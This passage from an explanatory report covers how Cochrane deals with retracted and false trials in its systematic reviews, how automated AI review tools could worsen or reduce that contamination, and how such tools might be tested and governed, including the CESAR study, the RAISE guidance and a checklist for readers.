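Cochrane considers the publisher of a review responsible for warning readers. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says editors should retract a review if they lose confidence in its conclusions because of retracted or corrected studies.

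Cochrane introduced a procedure based on these principles in 2026. Retraction Watch reports that just under 1% of Cochrane's 9,500 or so reviews had retracted papers in their analyses. The publisher adds a warning note to each affected review and asks its authors to assess how the retracted papers affect it, following Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies*. They check the other trials for notices, work out how much of the data came from retracted trials, and repeat the analyses without those trials. They then re-rate the certainty of the evidence and make a recommendation, and an editor decides whether to retract the review.

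Cochrane allows authors to remove a trial from a published review only as part of a full update, because the statistical model, certainty ratings and text may need to change, and a new publication date would imply that someone had searched for newer trials. The rule prevents careless corrections, but a retracted trial can remain in the pooled figures, with a warning note, until the authors have time to update the review.

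#### How much change is too much

Cochrane set no threshold for retracting a review because the people it consulted disagreed. Some thought 15% of the data coming from a retracted study was enough, others wanted more than 50%, and some thought a review should rarely be retracted for this reason alone. The Harbour trial has 17% of the participants in its meta-analysis but 13% of the weight, so whether it meets a 15% threshold depends on which measure is used. Boldt's starch trials fell below 15% on both measures, yet removing them changed the conclusion.

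Cochrane tested the procedure on a review of antioxidants for women with fertility problems. The review's main analysis of pregnancies included 37 trials, and journals had since retracted four of them.

| Trials removed | Odds ratio for pregnancy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.65 (1.43 to 1.89) |
| Badawy 2006 | 1.89 (1.62 to 2.19) |
| El Refaeey 2014 | 1.60 (1.39 to 1.84) |
| El Sharkwy 2019 | 1.56 (1.36 to 1.80) |
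| Ismail 2014 | 1.52 (1.32 to 1.75) |
| All four | 1.47 (1.18 to 1.82) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours antioxidants. In the Ismail trial, 42 of 85 women became pregnant with the supplement, compared with 1 of 85 with a placebo. The Badawy trial found fewer pregnancies with the supplement, so removing it makes antioxidants look more effective. The effects of retracted trials can partly cancel out, which is a good reason to remove them all together, as Cochrane's guidance recommends.

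The last row may come from a different statistical model, possibly a random-effects one. The fixed-effect method that reproduces the four single removals gives an odds ratio of about 1.56 when all four trials are removed, with a narrower interval than the published one. A re-analysis should keep the original model so that any change in the result comes from removing the trials.

Cochrane concluded that the retracted trials had no meaningful effect on the review's findings. That is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the change in its size may still matter to patients. If 20% of women became pregnant without antioxidants, an odds ratio of 1.65 would mean about 9 extra pregnancies per 100 women, and 1.47 would mean about 7. In a separate comparison of two antioxidants, the only trial with pregnancy data was also retracted, so removing it leaves no evidence on pregnancy for that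 comparison.

### Monitoring reviews after publication

According to Retraction Watch, a program called the Feet of Clay Detector flagged four retracted papers in the antioxidant review in December 2023. Cochrane added a warning a year later, and in March 2026 it added a note on how it will handle the affected studies. Finding the retractions sooner would not have shortened the time Cochrane took to respond.

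The idea of using software to stop retracted work spreading dates back to at least 2019, when *Retracted RCTs and clinical guidelines* (Wartolowska, 2019) described RetractoBot, an Oxford project to reduce citations of retracted papers. Cochrane also plans to alert its review authors automatically. The osteoporosis experiment suggests that emails alone will produce few corrections. *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, a response to the VITALITY study in The BMJ, suggests that AI and living reviews could speed up the process.

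Continuous checking could trigger a re-analysis if the publisher stored each review's list of trials, data table and analysis code. The system would work like this:

1. Every week, the software compares all the reports of each included trial with new retractions and expressions of concern.
2. When a person confirms a retraction, the publisher puts a dated warning on the review without waiting for its authors to reply.
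3. The software repeats every affected analysis without the retracted trials and shows the old and new results together.
4. It highlights any outcome that has no trials left, changes direction or significance, or has a new estimate outside the original confidence interval.
5. The authors and editor receive the results with a deadline, and the warning stays until the editor signs an assessment.

If a journal retracted the Harbour trial, the editor could learn within about a week that the risk ratio had moved from 0.77 to 0.85 and was no longer statistically significant. The software shouldn't rewrite the conclusion, because a person still has to judge the certainty of the remaining evidence. But the warning would protect readers even if the authors never answered.

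When a trial has an expression of concern, the software can run the same comparison while the journal investigates. Cochrane's guidance suggests that review authors consider moving such trials to "awaiting classification" at the next update. Assessing them along with the retracted trials can spare the authors from repeating the work if another retraction follows.

This system would still miss false trials that journals never retract. When published reviews include suspect trials, Cochrane recommends reporting those trials to the journals concerned, and encourages the reviews' authors to fully update the reviews using a tool such as INSPECT-SR. Jodi Schneider, who studies the continued use of retracted papers, suggested to Retraction Watch that Cochrane could later extend its procedure to trials that fail such an assessment.

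Public warnings would then need more care, because a warning based only on the illustrative check above would be wrong about two times in three, whereas a warning about a retraction repeats something a journal has already published. Software should send such suspicions privately to the review's authors and editor, who can investigate before telling readers.

### Who should sign the decision

Before publication, the two review authors who assessed a flagged trial should decide what to do with it, and one of them should sign the decision. Neither should have worked on the trial or have a stake in a competing treatment. The software's developer can't take over this responsibility, which Cochrane's joint position statement on AI leaves with the review's authors.

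At least one of the two reviewers should assess the trial before seeing the software's suggestion, since some of the reviewers who tested INSPECT-AI may have accepted its output without checking it. The signed record should include the evidence behind the flag, any reply from the trial's authors, and the reasons for the decision. The team needs the same record to clear a flagged trial as to exclude one, so that later readers can see why it overruled the software.

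After publication, the review's authors recommend what to do and the editor decides, so the editor should sign the note that readers see. If the authors miss the deadline, the editor can ask an independent statistician to finish the assessment from the stored data.

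## Testing an automated review against contaminated evidence

A signed record lets readers judge how one team handled a suspect trial, but it doesn't show whether automation makes reviews more or less trustworthy overall. Software could increase the harm from false trials by producing more reviews, retrieving more false trials for each one, or writing summaries that hide which trial the result depends on. It could also reduce the harm by checking trials that people would otherwise leave unchecked.

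### How automation could make matters worse

Automation lowers the cost of a review, so teams will probably produce more of them. Cochrane has warned that many AI products don't meet its principles of rigour, transparency and replicability, and that this risks "a surge in unreliable, biased and low-quality reviews". Even good software would increase the number of unreliable reviews to some extent. If 28% of reviews contain a false trial, doubling the number of reviews from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number with a false trial from 280 to 560. Each of those reviews would need its own correction, and few contaminated reviews are ever corrected.

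Several reviews of the same drug can seem to confirm each other independently even when they pool the same trials. Bryant's and Hill's reviews of ivermectin, for example, both included the Elgazzar trial.

The 28% comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that 6% of trials are false, that one trial being false has no bearing on the others, and that nobody checks. These are assumptions for illustration. If p is the share of trials that are false and n is the number of trials in the review, then:

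$$P(\text{at least one false trial}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Otto-SR's test on 12 Cochrane reviews gives realistic values for n. The original authors found an average of 5.3 eligible studies per review, and otto-SR found 9.5.

| | Original reviews | With otto-SR |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of trials | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Chance of at least one false trial | 28% | 44% |
| Expected number of false trials | 0.32 | 0.57 |
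| Expected share of false trials | 6% | 6% |
| Weight of each trial, if all are equal | 19% | 11% |
| Pooled risk ratio with one false trial at 0.50 and honest trials averaging 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Larger reviews are more likely to contain a false trial, but each false trial shifts the estimate less. On average, the distortion is the same for large reviews as for small ones.

Adding trials to a meta-analysis narrows its confidence interval but doesn't reduce the average distortion from false trials, so a larger review can report a wrong result with greater confidence. Suppose the drug has no effect, false trials average a risk ratio of 0.50, and every trial has a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale. If no trials were false, 2.5% of meta-analyses would show a significant benefit by chance. If 6% of trials were false, the share would rise to about 8% for meta-analyses of five trials and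 about 9% for meta-analyses of ten.

The result depends on the extra trials being false no more often than the others. If 12% of the trials that only otto-SR found were false, the overall share would rise to 8.6% and the chance that a review contains at least one would rise to 58%. Obscure trials that experts missed might well be less reliable, but nobody has compared them. Clustering lowers the chance that a review contains a false trial, because it concentrates the false trials in fewer reviews. Some of the extra trials probably appeared after the original searches, so a human team updating the reviews would have added them too.

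Summaries can do harm even when the number of false trials stays the same. A program could accurately report that three trials with 1,200 patients found 23% fewer deaths with the Harbour drug, without mentioning that the result is significant only because of one trial with 13% of the weight. A conventional review at least has a forest plot, which shows each trial's result and weight. A chatbot's paragraph usually has no such chart, and the free tools in the JMIR test often left out retractions too.

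Thomas and Hair write that "Summarisation is not synthesis" in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a set of slides on the main recommendations for AI in reviews. The recommendations also state that developers should not release systems that may amplify publication bias or produce misleading summaries.

### The case that automation would help

Few of the Cochrane reviews updated in 2022 clearly explained how the team had handled problematic studies, which casts doubt on the assumption above that the alternative to automation is a careful human team. When Cochrane helped to launch a survey on standards for review accuracy in 2025, it acknowledged that there was no consensus on how correct a review by humans alone should be.

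Software can run at least some checks on every trial. The illustrative check from the previous section catches 80% of false trials and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If a team dropped every flagged trial from a review of 9.5 trials, the chance that a false one remained would fall from 44% to 11%, well below the 28% for the smaller, unchecked review. A check that caught only 43% of false trials would lower the larger review's chance of including one to 28%.

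Excluding flagged trials removes about one sound trial per review, or fewer if a person checks the flags first. Automation also makes it easier to add large, honest trials soon after they appear, and these reduce the influence of the false ones, as the later ivermectin trials did.

The argument depends on whether a pipeline includes an integrity check and how much contaminated evidence that check catches. Nobody has measured whether existing software catches even 43%.

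### A test with planted trials

The usual way to test an automated review doesn't measure whether it can reject false trials. In *Evaluating AI-assisted systematic literature review* (2026), for example, researchers from Pfizer and Elicit scored an AI workflow against the published decisions of Cochrane reviews in 12 subject areas. Under that scoring, rejecting a false trial that a Cochrane review had included would count as a mistake.

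A better test would plant trials whose status the researchers already know. There appears to be no published study of this kind for whole reviews. It would need several types of trial:

| Trials in the test | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Retracted trials with their notices visible | Whether the pipeline looks up retractions |
| Retracted trials with every notice hidden | Whether it can find problems before a journal acts |
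| Unretracted trials that investigators judged false from the participant data | The same, without relying on a later retraction |
| Invented reports like Harbour | Whether it can detect a careful forgery |
| Sound trials with complete paperwork | Ordinary false alarms |
| Sound trials that are old, poorly documented or by authors with common names | Unfair exclusions |

A language model may have learned about a retraction in training or may find the notice online. To hide the retraction, the researchers could choose trials that journals retracted after the model's training ended, block web access, and supply copies of the databases from before the retraction. The software would then have the same evidence as a reviewer working before the retraction. These trials may still be easier to detect than the average untrustworthy trial, since someone did eventually catch them.

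Sound trials are harder to find than false ones. The best candidates are trials in which independent people have checked the participant data against hospital records. If the software flags one of these, adjudicators should still examine the evidence before scoring the flag as a false alarm. Each invented report needs a matching entry in a mock registry, and the researchers should rewrite some sound reports in the same style as the invented ones so that the software can't use style to tell them apart.

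#### How many trials the test needs

If 6% of trials were false, which is a realistic rate, the researchers would need 1,000 trials to include 60 false ones. They could instead plant 60 false trials among 240 sound ones, spread over about 30 reviews. If a pipeline caught 48 of the 60, its catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 88%. That interval is narrow enough to tell a useful check from a poor one, but too wide to rank two good ones.

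The share of flags that are correct would need adjusting for ordinary use, where a smaller proportion of trials is false. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the pipeline would flag 24 of the 240 sound trials in the test, so 48 of its 72 flags (67%) would be correct. In ordinary use, with 6% of trials false, only 34% of flags would be correct.

#### Who the software should compete against

The researchers should compare four methods: a human team working as usual, a human team using INSPECT-SR, the pipeline alone, and the pipeline with a person checking its output. They would assign reviews to each method at random, and no person would see the same review twice. Without the INSPECT-SR group, the pipeline could outperform the human team merely because that team had never looked for false trials.

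The participants would have to know that some trials might be planted, though not which ones. The warning would probably make them more suspicious than usual, so the test would overstate how well human reviewers normally detect such trials. Everyone involved would also have to keep the invented reports and the contaminated estimates out of the published literature.

#### What to measure

The most obvious measure is inclusion, the share of false trials that end up in the pooled estimate. Flagging needs a separate count, because a pipeline can flag a trial and then pool it anyway. The researchers should also record whether the stated reason was right, because a program that rejects Harbour only because its author forgot to mention funding hasn't detected that the trial is false.

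False alarms are the share of sound trials flagged, and wrongful exclusions are the share removed. Finally, the researchers should compare the team's pooled result with the result from the sound trials alone:

$$\text{shift} = \ln(RR_{\text{team}}) - \ln(RR_{\text{sound}})$$

The Harbour example shows why the test needs all of these measures:

| Trials the team pooled | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Difference from the sound result |
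|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.85 (0.65 to 1.10) | None |
| All three | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.98) | 9% lower |
| Third only | 0.85 (0.61 to 1.19) | None, but a 29% larger standard error |
| Harbour and third | 0.73 (0.54 to 0.99) | 14% lower |

Pooling only the third trial gives a shift of zero but discards the data from 400 genuine patients. The worst result comes from a pipeline that includes the forged trial and rejects the honest trial with poor paperwork. Across many reviews, the researchers should average the size of the shifts regardless of direction, because otherwise an exaggerated benefit in one review would cancel out a hidden benefit in another.

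They should also run the pipeline several times on the same reviews, since language models can give different answers to the same request. They should check whether each summary identifies conclusions that depend on a single trial or research group.

### What Cochrane's CESAR study measures

CESAR is the largest effort so far to test AI tools inside working Cochrane reviews. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August 2026. The study covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. For each task, the researchers compare a tool used alone and a tool used with people against the conventional method of two trained reviewers working independently.

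The design comes from the platform trials that tested several Covid-19 treatments at once. All the tools share one protocol and one comparison group, and the researchers can drop a weak tool or add a new one without starting again. This suits software that may be out of date before a conventional study ends.

Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a study of 10 to 15 review updates over six to eight months, with tools assigned by block randomisation. The reviews are a convenience sample and the analysis is descriptive, so the study may not show whether small differences between tools are real.

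The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, the highest-ranked of the nine that Cochrane shortlisted. Two of the nine dropped out because they had no public evaluation, and the other five are in reserve. The selection relied on information from the developers, and Cochrane left real-world testing to CESAR. Cochrane also excluded systems that carry out several tasks without human oversight, so CESAR won't show what happens when AI agents do a whole review and nobody reads the trials.

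Gartlehner declares that RTI International, one of his two listed institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal ties to either company.

#### When a tool fails

The researchers set limits in advance for dropping a tool. Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, lists them:

| Measure | Stop if the result is | Stop if the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
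| Sensitivity in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Share of major errors in extraction | Above 3% | Above 2% |

Gartlehner's slides have slightly different limits for extraction, including 90% and 98% for sensitivity. The limits are partly based on a 2025 Cochrane survey, which Flemyng (2025) describes in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*. The survey asked about searching, screening, tagging, extraction and risk of bias. In most cases, three-quarters of respondents would have set the lower limit higher, and three-quarters would have set the upper limit lower. The limits therefore reflect what reviewers expect, which may differ from what patients need.

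The interval rule is lenient when few studies are eligible. A tool that found 45 of 50 eligible studies would have a sensitivity of 90% and an upper limit of about 96%, so the researchers would keep it. A tool that found 90 of 100 would have the same sensitivity but an upper limit of 94.5%, so they would drop it.

#### Whether CESAR measures integrity

CESAR's other outcomes include the time each task takes, ease of use, and whether a tool finds the same studies when run ten times in a day. The researchers will also grade errors by severity and work out how those errors change the meta-analyses and certainty ratings. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner calls CESAR the first study that aims to measure how such errors affect a review's findings.

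However, none of the published outcomes covers retractions or integrity. CESAR defines an error as an incorrect screening decision or extracted value. If a tool and two human reviewers all include a false trial and copy its numbers accurately, then by this definition the tool has made no error and the downstream effect is zero. Cochrane's policy on problematic studies still applies to the reviews, so review authors may catch such a trial separately, but that would not be evidence about the tool.

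The researchers could fill this gap by adding integrity assessment to the platform, which is designed to accept further review stages. They could test this stage with planted trials in a separate exercise, so that the trials never enter a real review.

Cochrane expected the first findings before the end of 2026, but none appear to have come out by early December.

### What RAISE and Cochrane's guidance require

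More than 30 authors from review organisations around the world wrote RAISE, the recommendations that Cochrane used to choose the tools. According to Thomas and Hair, RAISE began with a survey that drew 164 responses and now consists of three papers. One sets out what reviewers, methodologists, organisations and developers should do, another covers building and evaluating tools, and the third, RAISE 3, explains how to choose and use them. The current version dates from March 2026.

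Under RAISE 3, reviewers should assess a tool before using it. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, group the main questions under five headings: the tool's purpose, its training and test data, its measured performance, the skills needed to use it, and its terms of use. The reviewer then decides whether to use the tool, use it with safeguards, or not use it.

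Flemyng lists reasons to stop before using a tool, such as performance claims based only on the developer's own studies, validation that nobody could repeat, or terms that let the company train on uploaded papers with no way to opt out. Otto-SR's best results come from its developers, so a team offered the tool today would first have to look for independent evidence.

The March guidance sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces in its announcement of the CESAR tools:

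| Category | What the review team must do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Check the output, typically by reading all of it, and correct it where necessary |
| Requires validation within the review | Measure the tool's performance in this review and show that it is adequate |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat the output as a starting point or an addition to established methods |
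| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on it |

The category depends on both the task and the type of tool. A search agent such as Undermind is acceptable for early exploration of a subject, but teams should not use it for the formal search. A person has to verify any protocol a chatbot drafts. Using AI for screening, extraction or quality assessment requires validation within the review. For example, a team might have two people screen a sample of records and compare their decisions with the tool's before it screens the rest.

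No tool based on a language model is recommended unconditionally for these judgements. Flemyng says the current advice for all such tools is to proceed with safeguards, because their inner workings are poorly understood.

Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, ask review authors to report the AI tool's name, version and dates of use, explain what it did, justify its use and describe its limitations. Authors must also declare any interest in the tool and should share prompts, outputs and code where practical. Cochrane reviews now have a subheading for this information, and Cochrane (2026) reports that researchers are updating PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, to cover AI.

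A team could follow all this advice and still pool the Harbour trial. Validating a tool means comparing its decisions with human ones, and two people screening for relevance would include Harbour. The position statement requires authors to show that AI won't compromise the integrity of their review, and a strict editor could read this as covering false trials. But neither the statement nor the framework's main questions mention checking for retractions or false data.

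Cochrane's separate policy on problematic studies should fill the gap for its own reviews, but reviews published elsewhere may have no such policy. The simplest improvement would be to add a line to the AI disclosure listing which retraction and integrity checks the software ran, which ones people did, and which were not done.

### A checklist for judging an AI-assisted review

A reader can answer most of these questions from the methods section, the list of excluded studies and the forest plot.

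1. **When did the team last check for retractions?** Look for a date close to submission, the sources used, and a mention of expressions of concern. Then look up the two or three trials with the most weight yourself, because a journal may have retracted one since.
2. **Did anyone assess whether the trials were genuine?** The review should name a tool such as INSPECT-SR and say how many trials received the full assessment. A risk-of-bias rating or a search that found no retractions is not a substitute.
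3. **Which trials did the team exclude, and why?** The reasons should follow rules set out in the protocol and should separate evidence against the data from missing paperwork.
4. **Does the conclusion survive without the most influential trials?** Check it without each research group's trials as well as without each trial. If the review doesn't report this, the weights and intervals in the forest plot are enough for a rough calculation.
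5. **What did the AI do?** The authors should name the tool and version, list the steps it carried out, and report how it performed in this review. An accuracy figure from the developer's website is not enough.
6. **Did a person check every number in the main analysis against the trial reports?** A sample may be enough for background details, but one pair of swapped death counts can reverse a result.
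7. **Who takes responsibility?** Named authors should have made the final decisions about doubtful trials and declared any financial interest in the software.

If the answer to the second question is no, the review is best treated as a summary of what the trials reported. Anyone considering changing a treatment because of it should first find out whether someone else has assessed the trials that most influence its result.
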